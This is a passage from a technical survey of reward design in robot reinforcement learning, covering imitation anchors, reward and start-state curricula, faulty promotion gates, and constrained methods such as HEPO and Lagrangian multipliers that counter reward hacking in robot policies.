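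The main difficulty is choosing $r$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Their tests used the same kinds of environment as the earlier work, so nobody has yet shown that either bound is useful for a robot arm. Camera images would make classification harder, since the classifier would have to detect unfamiliar views.

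### Can the policy surpass what it imitates?

A strong imitation loss on a fixed set of demonstrations limits the policy to the level of its demonstrator. This is a common objection to imitation, and it is why Nair and colleagues introduced their filter. A reference penalty has a similar limit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that a weak reference fundamentally limits the trained policy, while loosening the penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy again.

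In practice, policies often surpass their demonstrators. Zhu and colleagues' arms earned higher returns than the people who had trained them, and in one task found a new way to clear blocks from a table even though the imitation reward initially discouraged it. Wang and colleagues' policy learned to move the arm straight to a window handle instead of up and then back down, as the policy cloned from demonstrations did. This nearly halved the number of steps.

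To improve on the demonstrator, a policy usually has to rely on the reward. Lowering the imitation weight, or using a filter that relies on the critic, lets a sound reward correct the demonstrator's mistakes, but it also lets a flawed reward override the demonstrator's correct behaviour. Self-imitation with a true success check is a better compromise, because the imitated behaviour can improve with the policy while the check still excludes failures.

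### When copying successes makes a policy worse

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) proves that a popular form of self-imitation can make a policy steadily worse. This method trains one policy for many tasks and treats every attempt as a success at whatever it achieved. For example, if the robot tries to open the upper drawer but opens the middle one, the attempt becomes a training example for "open the middle drawer".

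Suppose the wide grip opens the middle drawer 30% of the time and the upper drawer 60%, while the narrow grip opens the middle drawer 90% of the time and never the upper one. A good policy uses the narrow grip for the middle drawer and the wide grip for the upper one. In 100 attempts at each instruction, it opens the middle drawer 90 times with the narrow grip and 30 times with the wide grip, by accident, while trying to open the upper drawer. A policy cloned from these examples uses the wide grip a quarter of the time when told to open the middle drawer, so it succeeds 75% of the time instead of 90%.

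Eysenbach and colleagues split the procedure into two steps. The first averages the behaviour from all tasks, and the second gives more weight to actions that work for the current task. The second step always helps, but the first can do more harm than the second repairs. In their example, the two steps together produced a 13% loss. A larger network or more data would not help, because the cause is the mixture of behaviour in the training set.

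The loss doesn't occur if all the attempts have the same fixed goal, because there is nothing to average. Each round only increases the weight of actions that lead to success, and with exact updates the process converges to the best policy. That is why filtered cloning improved the drawer policy in the first example. A robot with several tasks can avoid the averaging by keeping the original instruction with each attempt and discarding failures, as Kripner and Straka did. Nair and colleagues also relabel attempts with the goals they happened to reach, but they train the critic on the relabelled attempts instead of cloning them.

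### Better exploration or a real anchor

Most of the gains in robot manipulation described here could come from easier exploration. Demonstrations lead the policy to reward, and the cloning loss keeps it from forgetting. Those benefits would appear even if imitation did nothing to stop a policy from exploiting a bad reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to exploration, and Nair and colleagues include the word "exploration" in their paper's title.

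These experiments show that imitation can get an arm out of a local optimum, but they don't test whether it can stop an arm from learning a hack that scores higher than completing the task. No such hack was available, because Wang and colleagues' sparse reward is task success itself, and the stacking rewards are highest when the tower is complete.

A suitable control would train four groups of policies from the same starting policy and with the same amount of practice, using either the true reward or the proxy, each with and without imitation. It would then score all four groups on both rewards. If imitation only helps exploration, it should raise the success rate of policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on the proxy should score the same or higher on the proxy with imitation, perhaps because they find the hack sooner. If imitation acts as an anchor, policies trained on the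 proxy should succeed more often with imitation than without it, but earn less proxy reward.

A lower proxy score might also mean that imitation had slowed training. To check this, the experimenter could reduce the imitation weight to zero and keep training. If the proxy score then rose while success fell, imitation had been keeping the policy from exploiting the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments come closest to this design. They test the proxy with and without a penalty, but the true reward only without one. In traffic and insulin dosing, policies trained on the true reward did well without help from the base policy. Exploration was therefore not the main obstacle, and the penalty probably acted as an anchor. In tomato watering, the penalised proxy did better than the true reward alone (9.2 against 8.5), which suggests that the base policy also made learning easier there.

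The drawer task would suit the full test on a robot arm, because Luo and colleagues have already measured both groups without imitation. The two missing groups would add a cloning loss on attempts the simulator had confirmed as successes. If that loss keeps the policy tied to the real task, wrong-drawer failures under Robometer should rise by much less than the 10.9 points measured without it, even if the policy earns a lower Robometer score.

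## Reward and task curricula

A curriculum trains a policy on an easier version of a problem before the full version. Robotics projects use three main schedules:

- The task reward comes first, and side terms such as penalties for jerky motion come later.
- A dense proxy comes first and then fades out, leaving only the true reward.
- The reward stays fixed, and the starting positions or scenes get harder.

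Of the three schedules, only fading out a proxy reward changes the final objective. For example, replacing a flawed distance reward with a success reward removes the proxy's wrong optimum. The other two schedules end with the reward that training would have used anyway. They can help a policy get past a local optimum, but if a behaviour that fails the task scores highest under the final reward, it will still score highest after the curriculum.

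### Task first, side terms later

Side terms in the reward, such as an energy penalty, can keep a policy from learning the task. In the earlier example, the arm stood still to save energy because moving scored higher only once the policy succeeded more than half the time. If training starts without the penalty, every extra success raises the return. Once the policy reaches 95% success, moving still scores higher than standing still when the original penalty of 0.05 points per step is restored. But if the penalty rises above 0.095 points per step, standing still scores higher again, even though the policy has already learned the task.

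Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, turn this idea into a general method. They split the reward into a base part, which covers the task and any shaping that helps the robot learn it, and an auxiliary part for the side terms:

$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{base}} + w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

Training starts at $w = 0$ and ends at a target weight that the designer chooses.

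The switch comes when the base reward stops improving. The program smooths the average base reward and fits a straight line to its recent values using Huber regression, which limits the influence of outliers. It switches once the slope has stayed below 0.001 for ten readings, provided the base reward exceeds 1.5 times what a random policy earned in the first 10,000 steps. Without that condition, the flat stretch before any learning would count as a plateau. The weight then rises linearly to its target over 200,000 steps.

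Changing the reward during training would normally leave outdated rewards in the stored experience. Freitag and colleagues avoid this by storing the base and auxiliary rewards separately and recomputing $r_w$ each time training reuses a sample. This requires an algorithm that learns from old data, such as SAC or TD3, so it would not work with PPO.

Tests of the reward curriculum used four simulated arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark, with penalties for large actions and for abrupt changes in action or joint velocity. At a target weight of 0.25, success averaged 62.1% for policies trained on the full reward from the start and 97.6% for those trained with the curriculum. On a mobile robot that had to drive to a goal, the curriculum raised success from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three target weights. Each setting had three training runs.

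On the arm tasks, the curriculum policies succeeded less often at a weight of 0.5 than at 0.25, though still clearly more often than the baseline. At 0.75, the success rates of both the curriculum policies and the baseline were close to 0%. The formula shrinks the task reward as it enlarges the side terms, so the side terms count a third as much as the task reward at 0.25 and three times as much at 0.75.

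Policies trained with the curriculum and baseline policies trained without it end up with the same reward function, so comparing their scores shows what went wrong with the baseline. On the task of pulling a cube with a tool, at a weight of 0.25, SAC averaged 0.00 points per step without the curriculum and 0.29 with it. The baseline was at a local optimum, since a much higher-scoring policy existed. Freitag and colleagues call such cases reward hacking.

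The failure at 0.75 may instead occur because the reward's optimum is the wrong behaviour. Suppose the successful SAC policy in the tool task earned an average base reward of 0.6 (a made-up value). Its side penalties must then have averaged 0.64, because 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.29. At a weight of 0.75, the same behaviour would score 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.64 = −0.33, and its score would be negative for any assumed base reward above about 0.44. A motionless arm incurs no penalties, so it would score at least zero unless its base reward were negative. A slower, smoother policy might still beat standing still, but training with the curriculum did not find one.

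The mobile robot provided a clearer example. Its side terms reward smooth driving at the right speed, and at a weight of 0.5 they can add up to 0.75 points per step. In one version, the weighting also halved the 10-point reward for reaching the goal. Seven steps of ideal driving were then worth more than arriving, and arriving ended the attempt. Freitag and colleagues found that the robot could now score higher by pursuing only the side terms. They fixed this by keeping the goal reward at 10 throughout.

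The exact schedule mattered less than learning the task first. Most rules for timing the switch did about equally well. A fixed switch after 250,000 steps came too early but still beat the baseline. Changing the weight all at once worked nearly as well as changing it gradually. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that the benefit came mainly from the network weights learned in the first phase. Deleting the old samples at the switch made little difference. In the 2026 tests, deleting them made training less stable, but final performance was similar.

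The designer still has to choose the target weight, whereas methods that treat task success as a constraint can adjust such weights automatically.

### A proxy that fades out

A policy may learn useful skills from a proxy and lose them once the proxy is removed. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, tested removing a proxy partway through training on a simulated arm that had to lift a block. A network estimated the block's position from one camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. The proxy was a dense reward based on this estimate, so it could favour a position slightly off the block. After a set number of episodes, training switched to an accurate reward for completed stages, which gave 1 point per step for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it.

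Policies trained with the switch lifted the block in 99% of test attempts, compared with 65% for the dense reward alone and 60% for the stage reward alone. The arm therefore kept the skills it had learned under the proxy and improved further. A dense reward computed from the block's exact position did equally well, which suggests that the camera error caused the original dense reward's lower success rate.

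In a simpler reaching task, the researchers turned the camera by 10°, which made the position estimates much worse. Measured with true positions, the policy that kept the dense reward then scored about 105, while the policy that switched scored about 175, almost the same as with the original camera angle. These results come from three training runs per setting, all in simulation. The method also needs a reliable check that the task is complete.

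Fading out the proxy can fail if the behaviour it teaches never succeeds, so the proxy has to produce some successes first. An arm that had learned to retreat under an uncapped clearance reward would get nothing from a sparse success reward, whichever way it moved. It would therefore keep retreating, even though retreating was no longer optimal.

Recent projects use different schedules to fade out reward guidance. *AtomicRL* reduces the weight of its dense reward linearly during training. *LaGEA* (2025) adds feedback from a vision-language model only where the task reward signals failure, and reduces the weight of that feedback as the policy becomes more successful. The task reward keeps its full weight throughout.

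Halfway through training a robot hand, *Dex4D* (2026) abruptly removes the rewards for bringing the hand and fingers close to the object, and keeps those for moving the object to its goal. At the same point, it raises the penalty on large actions fivefold and switches from training on bottles to training on all kinds of object. Because these three changes happen together, it is hard to tell which of them helps.

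The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt changes in a curriculum can disrupt the critic's value estimates or leave the policy optimised for an intermediate objective. It recommends measuring performance on the final task throughout training.

### Starting next to the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg 15 cm tall. The obvious dense reward penalises the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg. Florensa (2017) describes in *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* how, with that reward, the arm smashed the ring against the peg. The arm never learned to lift the ring over the top.

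Whether this is only a local optimum depends on how long an attempt lasts. Suppose the stuck ring is 5 cm from its target, and lifting it over the top takes 60 steps at an average distance of 12 cm (all made-up values). Over 500 steps, the limit in these experiments, staying stuck loses 0.05 × 500 = 25 points and the detour loses 0.12 × 60 = 7.2, so staying stuck is only a local optimum. If attempts lasted fewer than 144 steps, staying stuck would lose fewer points than the detour, and the highest-scoring behaviour would be to leave the ring stuck.

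Florensa and colleagues replaced the distance reward with a sparse one, paid only when the ring is within 3 cm of the bottom of the peg. To make that reward reachable, they start training close to the goal and work backwards:

1. Place the ring at the goal, take random actions, and record the states that the arm passes through.
2. Train the policy from a sample of these states, along with some from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget them.
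3. Keep the starting states from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time.
4. Take random actions from those states to find new ones nearby, and repeat from step 2.

The success limits in step 3 exclude starts that always lead to failure or always to success, because these give the policy gradient no signal. The method finds new starts by taking actions rather than by choosing joint angles at random, which could place the arm inside the peg.

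Without the curriculum, policies trained from the full range of starting states succeeded about 10% of the time on the ring task and 2% of the time on a second task, inserting and turning a key. They succeeded reliably only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. With the curriculum, the arm learned to complete both tasks from a wide range of distant starting states.

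Changing the starting states does not change which policy is best, as long as training covers all the states that matter, because a policy that does as well as possible from every state is best for any mix of them. Even with the better starts, though, the distance reward could do harm. When Florensa and colleagues added it to the curriculum, performance on the key task dropped considerably, while the ring task was little affected. The key has to go in, turn, go farther in and turn back, so its distance from the final position is a poor guide to progress.

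The method assumes that the program can place the robot in any state and that random actions can lead from the goal back to the normal starting states. A simulator easily meets the first assumption, but a physical robot usually does not. The second assumption would fail for tasks that are hard to reverse, such as pouring or cutting.

Training can avoid the need for random actions by working backwards through the states of a recorded demonstration. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) does this with a single demonstration per task. Once the policy succeeds from the demonstration's first state, training moves on to other starting states, favouring those from which the policy sometimes succeeds. With a sparse reward, average success reached nearly 100% within an hour on 14 ManiSkill3 tasks, including peg insertion. Removing the demonstrator's actions made little difference, so the method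 does not depend on copying them.

Those 14 tasks include the four arm tasks that Freitag and colleagues used, but without penalties for jerky motion. A sparse reward and well-chosen starting states can produce success, but they don't make the motion smooth.

Another approach divides the task into subtasks and gives a sparse reward for each. *LEACL* (2026) uses a language model to choose the subtasks. Its method did significantly better than LEAGUE, which uses dense shaping rewards, on four of five manipulation tasks. The paper attributes part of the difference to dense rewards, which can make a policy favour intermediate progress over finishing the task.

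### Adding obstacles in stages

*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the scenes progressively harder, rather than the starting positions. A frozen VLA model, π0.5, proposes the next eight steps of motion. A much smaller policy takes this proposal and the positions of the robot and any obstacles, and chooses the robot's movements. This policy trains first without obstacles, then with stationary ones, and finally with moving ones.

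The proposed motion keeps the small policy on the task while it learns to avoid obstacles. At each step, the policy earns a reward for staying near the proposed path, whatever its speed, so it can wait or go around an obstacle without losing much reward. It earns separate rewards for grasping and for succeeding at the task, and collisions incur a penalty.

Across six simulated settings with obstacles, the arm completed the task without a collision in 52.8% of attempts. The best alternative, which corrected the VLA model's actions with a geometric safety filter, reached 23.7%. Without obstacles, the small policy did at least as well as the VLA model alone. In 15 trials per setting on a physical arm, collision rates fell from 73–100% to 20–40%, and collision-free success rose from 0–20% to 47–60%.

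When Zou and colleagues removed both the proposed motion and the reward for following it, the policy never completed the cube-picking task, even without obstacles. It collided in only 13% of attempts with stationary obstacles and 1.6% with moving ones, so it would have looked excellent if judged only by collisions. Zou and colleagues did not test the full system without its three-stage curriculum, so the curriculum's contribution is unknown.

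The reward also changes between stages. The collision penalty has a weight of 0 in the first stage and 1 afterwards. A bonus for progress along the path shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0, while the reward for staying near the path rises from 0.4 to 0.6. In the last stage, an arm that waits near the path can therefore earn up to 0.6 points per step, a discounted total of up to 3 points at the discount factor of 0.8, while task success earns 1.2. If success ended the attempt, waiting could score higher than finishing, and the policy might finish mainly because of what it had learned in earlier stages. The arm completed most of its tasks, but the final reward still needs to be checked separately from the curriculum.

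### Gates that promote too easily

Many curricula have a gate, a test the policy must pass to reach the next stage. If the gate measures the wrong thing, a policy can pass without learning the skill. Bora found this problem in the same simulated humanoid that crept forward when it should have stood still. The robot had to follow a reference motion that lifted one leg. The curriculum made the motion larger whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (about 14°).

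All seven increases passed the gate almost as soon as the schedule allowed, although the robot kept both feet on the ground. The hip of the leg it should have lifted missed its target by 1.03 radians (59°), while the recorded average error was 0.06 to 0.07.

Averaging hid the failure. Suppose one of $n$ joints misses its target by $e^*$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the motion, and every other error is at most $\epsilon$. The average error $\bar e$ then satisfies

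$$\bar e \le \frac{\rho\, e^*}{n} + \epsilon$$

A gate with threshold $\tau$ therefore accepts any miss smaller than $n(\tau - \epsilon)/\rho$. With ten joints and $\rho$ of about 0.3, the hip's error added only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.031 radians to the average. If the other errors are at most 0.035, the gate accepts misses of up to 10 × 0.215 / 0.3 = 7.2 radians, which is more than a full turn, so no error that the hip could physically make would have failed the test.

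The same thing could happen with a robot arm. Suppose a curriculum adds obstacles once average success over five pillar positions reaches 80%. A policy that always succeeds with four positions and never with the fifth would meet that threshold.

Measuring the outcome directly did not solve the problem at first, because the measurements were taken during training, when the program adds random noise to the actions. The recorded foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target, but without the noise the robot did not lift its foot at all. Noise of about 40° in the ankle commands had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons of load.

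Bora proposes a gate with two requirements. The largest error in any joint that the motion uses must be small, and the foot must leave the ground, meaning that it carries less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the motion and reaches a minimum height. The test should use the policy without exploration noise. A requirement that the robot not fall would add nothing, because a robot with both feet on the ground passes it easily.

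The new thresholds also have to be achievable. Bora once required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the motion, but the half-size reference motion reached only about 30% when played directly on the robot. Playing the reference first would have shown that the threshold was too high. Some of the leg-lift references were also impossible to follow, because they put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration, and none produced a real leg-lift. A stricter gate would have exposed the problem earlier but not fixed it.

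Bora argues that training optimises against a gate just as it does against a reward, because the gate selects which policies advance. That explanation doesn't fit the leg-lift well, because the gate never rejected a policy, so it selected nothing, and the robot received no reward for being promoted. The leg-lift looks more like a faulty measurement than reward hacking. Bora's advice to count how often a gate rejects policies, and to distrust one that never does, still applies.

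The curriculum can also change the objective by accident. Bora's saved policies did not include the curriculum's current level, so a robot that had trained at speeds of up to 1.7 m/s restarted the next stage at 1.0 m/s. The curriculum did not raise that speed again for 2,000 training iterations, so the robot had no practice at the faster speeds until then.

Final evaluations had similar faults. In one test, a sideways push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. All the robots started together, so every push arrived at the same point in their stride, and testing more robots would not have corrected the error. When Bora randomised the timing and pooled four directions, the fall rates for walking robots were 3% and 47% respectively. Another script took the largest push that the robot survived in any one direction and reported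 that the robot could survive it in every direction.

All of these examples come from one training seed of one simulated humanoid. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that did catch a failure in robot arms. Two simulated arms, trained with a reward written by a language model, had to lift a pot 5 cm while keeping it level. A vision-language model judged the result from images and recorded measurements, and did not promote the policy because the pot had never reached the required height.

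The policy failed because its reward gave too little weight to lifting. The lifting term was 80 times the square of the height in metres, which is only 0.2 points at 5 cm, while the balance term had a weight of 2. If the balance term depends on the cosine of the tilt, a pot left on the table earns the full 2 points, and tilting it by more than about 26° during a 5 cm lift loses more than the lift gains. The system removed the square, raised the lifting weight to 200 and halved the balance weight, so that a 5 cm lift earned 10 points and perfect balance earned 1. The next policy lifted the pot and passed. However, if repeated revisions of the reward all fail, the system picks the best policy so far and moves on to the next subtask anyway.

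## Requiring task success as a constraint

Most of the rewards described so far add task success to other terms, so a policy can make up for failing the task by scoring well on the others. With a constraint, the designer instead sets a minimum level of task success and uses the other terms only to choose among policies that reach it.

### Multipliers as automatic weights

Suppose a policy should earn as much heuristic return $H(\pi)$ as possible (from dense terms such as clearance) while its task return $J(\pi)$ stays at or above some level $b$. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, rewrites this as

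$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; H(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J(\pi) - b\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. If the policy falls short of $b$, the bracket is negative and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the total as low as you like, so a failing policy can't win. If the policy meets the requirement, the lowest total is at $\lambda = 0$ (or the bracket is zero), and only $H$ counts. Training alternates between improving the policy, with $\lambda$ as the weight on task reward, and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while $J$ is below $b$ and falls while it is above. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that the standard form of this method converges to the best permitted policy in the limit of infinite data.

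In the pillar task with the uncapped clearance reward, the arm earned 50 points for retreating and 3 plus the bonus for doing the task, so the bonus had to exceed 47. An engineer who requires 95% success does not need to calculate the bonus. The multiplier acts as the bonus, growing while the arm retreats too often and settling at about 47. The arm still retreats in 5% of attempts, because retreating earns more clearance reward and the requirement allows that many failures.

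Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, used this approach to make a simulated four-legged robot walk at a set speed with as little power as possible. With a fixed power penalty, the largest weight they tried left the robot standing still at every target speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. With the next largest weight, the robot exceeded the 0.5 m/s target by 0.13 m/s, with a power penalty of 251 watts. When they made the speed a constraint instead, the robot exceeded the target by 0.05 m/s and the penalty was 143 watts. With a single multiplier, the robot alternated between walking too slowly and too fast before training converged, so they trained a network to output a different multiplier for each state.

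They also trained a physical Sawyer arm to reach a target while keeping a cube in its gripper visible to a camera 95% of the time. Training put all the weight on visibility at first, then shifted about 80% of it to reaching once the arm met the visibility requirement.

### HEPO

A fixed level $b$ requires the designer to know roughly what the robot can achieve. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, avoid this by comparing the policy with a second one, $\pi_H$, which trains on the heuristic reward alone. Their method, HEPO, solves

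$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

The policy may use the heuristic reward as long as it does the task at least as well as a policy that cares about nothing else. With a multiplier $\alpha$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) + \alpha\,\big(J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)\big)$$

Changing $\pi$ does not affect $J(\pi_H)$, so that term drops out when the policy updates. What remains is $(1+\alpha)J(\pi) + H(\pi)$, which is an ordinary return with the step reward

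$$(1+\alpha)\,r(s_t, a_t) + h(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $h$ the heuristic reward. The derivative of the whole expression with respect to $\alpha$ is $J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)$. Since $\alpha$ minimises, it moves the other way:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha - \eta\,[J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)]\big)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ = 0.40, the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, and $J$ is the success rate. If $\pi$ succeeds in 70% of attempts and $\pi_H$ in 50%, $\pi$ leads by 0.20, so $\alpha$ falls to 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. The weight on task reward drops from 1.40 to 1.30, which gives the heuristic more influence. If $\pi_H$ then improves to 60% and $\pi$ slips to 30%, $\pi$ trails by 0.30, so $\alpha$ rises to 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 and the weight on task reward rises to 1.45. The experiments use a smaller step size of 0.01, start from $\alpha$ = 0, and smooth the updates with the median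 of recent gap estimates.

Unlike the scheduled weights in a curriculum, $\alpha$ responds to measured task performance and can rise again late in training.

### Sharing data between two policies

Training two policies would normally take twice as many rollouts. HEPO collects half of each batch with $\pi$ and half with $\pi_H$, then trains both policies on the whole batch. Each rollout gets both a task score and a heuristic score. When a policy learns from the other's actions, it weights each action by the ratio of its own probability of taking that action to the other policy's. PPO's limit on these ratios keeps unusual actions from dominating the update. HEPO uses the same number of rollouts as ordinary PPO but has to keep two policies in memory.

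HEPO builds on EIPO, a method that *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced for exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses can distract a policy from a task it could already do. EIPO requires the policy to match the best possible task return. That value is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return instead. Only one of the two policies collects data at a time, and they swap when the training objective stops improving.

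Across 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% probability of beating a policy trained on task reward alone, compared with 49% for a policy with an ordinary exploration bonus. In a small navigation test, EIPO's weight on task reward fell until the agent began to find the goal, then rose.

The choice of reference policy makes a large difference on robots. If EIPO's reference policy were optimal, the constraint would force the trained policy to be optimal too, a guarantee HEPO lacks. But a robot trained on a sparse reward alone often learns very little, which makes the constraint easy to satisfy. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving HEPO a reference trained on task reward alone, in three tasks that included opening a cabinet with a Franka arm. Performance fell notably, sometimes below that of the heuristic policy. Alternating data collection between the two policies also hurt performance.

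### Results on 29 simulated tasks

The main comparison covered nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and 20 tasks from the Bi-DexHands benchmark, which uses two robot hands. Five of the Isaac Gym tasks involve walking or flying, so 24 of the 29 tasks involve manipulation. The benchmarks supplied the heuristic rewards, which experts had tuned heavily. In the manipulation tasks, the task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

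The scores below come from the conference version by Lee and colleagues. They are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the average heuristic policy on each task scores 1. Each score is the mean of the middle half of all runs, with five runs per task.

| Training objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Sum of the two, with equal weights | 0.84 |
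| Heuristic reward reduced on a schedule (HuRL) | 0.70 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| EIPO | 0.27 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

HEPO had a moderate advantage over the heuristic policy, with a 62% chance of doing better in a given comparison and a confidence interval entirely above 50%. Equal weights worked best for the plain sum on the three tasks where the researchers tried several settings, but other weights might suit other tasks. Part of HEPO's value is that it depends less on this choice, since it did well over a wide range of weights on those three tasks and the plain sum did not.

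Lee and colleagues use these results to argue against the long-standing aim of designing rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee applies to the policy that training would reach with unlimited data, and it doesn't ensure that a policy will beat the heuristic policy after a realistic amount of training. Potential-based shaping, which has this guarantee, scored even lower than the task reward alone. They propose aiming for improvement over a known policy instead.

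The argument is sound but limited, and the experiment is a weak test of shaping. The shaping term was $\gamma h_{t+1} - h_t$, which uses the heuristic reward as the potential, and the benchmarks' heuristic rewards contain terms such as penalties for large actions. An arm that slows down would gain potential without getting closer to the goal. Learned progress scores make more suitable potentials, and they did help in the experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Krack and colleagues. The low score therefore shows that turning an existing reward into a potential can fail badly, but it doesn't show that shaping fails in general.

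### Rewards written by students

Twelve graduate students with varying experience in machine learning and robotics each wrote a heuristic reward for the cabinet task in a short time. They could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward. Half used HEPO and half used PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one method. The researchers then trained new policies on each of the 12 final rewards with both methods. A score of 1 means performance equal to that of PPO trained on the benchmark's own reward.

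| Student's reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, heuristic only | 1.60 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.62 | 0.00 |
| HEPO | 2.12 | 0.96 | 2.13 | 0.07 | 1.68 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.09 | 0.00 |

HEPO scored significantly higher than PPO with nine of the twelve rewards. Across all twelve, the middle half of runs averaged 0.94 with HEPO and 0.44 with PPO. However, HEPO matched or clearly beat the policy trained on the experts' reward with only eight of the rewards, and achieved almost nothing with the other four.

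With rewards 2, 5 and 6, HEPO scored more than two and a half times as high as PPO. These rewards had the same terms as the benchmark's reward but different weights. In reward 5, for example, the penalty on actions had a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. An automatic multiplier should be good at correcting a poor balance between terms. Five of the students' rewards beat the benchmark's even with plain PPO, so the benchmark's reward was not an especially high standard on this task.

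### When the heuristic policy never succeeds

HEPO's four failures all occurred where the heuristic policy $\pi_H$ scored zero, which the constraint explains. If $\pi_H$ never succeeds, then $J(\pi_H) = 0$ and the constraint requires only $J(\pi) \ge 0$. When the task reward is 0 or 1, every policy satisfies this, even one that never moves. The gap $J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)$ therefore can't be negative, so $\alpha$ stays at its starting value of zero.

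HEPO then maximises $J + H$, so the only remaining protection is the task reward, which has a weight of 1. Whether completing the task scores highest depends on the sizes of the two rewards. In the pillar task with the uncapped clearance reward and a bonus of 10, $\pi_H$ learns to retreat, HEPO's constraint has no effect, and retreating still scores highest. With the capped reward, the outcome again depends on the size of the bonus.

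Students' rewards 9 and 12 had a similar error in which the distance term had the wrong sign, so the arm earned more by moving away from the cabinet. Nobody reported a competent policy's score, so these runs can't show whether retreating maximized HEPO's combined reward or the arm never found the handle. In either case the constraint had nothing to enforce. Across the 12 rewards, HEPO's score correlated with the heuristic policy's at 0.9.

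The constraint is also closely related to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, under which a policy hacks if its true return falls below that of a base policy. If $\pi_H$ is the base policy and $J$ is the true return, HEPO's constraint forbids hacking in this sense. However, $\pi_H$ trains on the proxy alone, so it may itself be hacking the proxy. For many robots, a policy cloned from demonstrations would be a better reference. If the cloned policy succeeds half the time, a policy that retreats violates the constraint, and $\alpha$ rises until retreating no longer earns the most reward. Lee and colleagues did not test this variant.

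A fixed requirement, as in the walking experiment, would also keep pushing the policy to succeed. Either option can remove a wrong optimum, but a policy that has not yet succeeded still needs demonstrations, easier starting positions or dense rewards to succeed for the first time.

The constraint also depends on the accuracy of the task reward, $J$. If Robometer supplied $J$ in the drawer task, a policy could satisfy the constraint by opening the wrong drawer.

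A designer who knows how a policy exploits its reward can limit those exploits directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot whose sensor counted covered dirt as clean. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered dirt and disposed of none. When training included a fixed penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and demonstrations made up half of each batch, the robot disposed of two pieces out of four and covered none. In this small world, the sensor's total gain always equals the number of disposals plus exploits. A hard cap of $K$ exploits would therefore guarantee at least the sensor's gain minus $K$ in real disposals, although Osei trained with the fixed penalty rather than a cap. The proof requires a complete list of exploits, which a robot arm's designer is unlikely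 to have.

### Limits on collision cost

Safe reinforcement learning usually reverses the roles and makes task reward the objective, with a limit on cost:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $C$ is the expected cost, such as the number of collisions per attempt, and $d$ is the most the designer will accept. The multiplier $\lambda$ now sets the weight of the penalty, so the reward at each step is $r - \lambda c$.

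Maximising task return under a safety limit keeps the arm working because extra caution adds no reward. An uncapped clearance reward is higher at 50 cm than at 10 cm, but both distances satisfy the limit. Retreating also satisfies the limit but has a task return of zero, so any policy that sometimes succeeds while staying within the limit is better.

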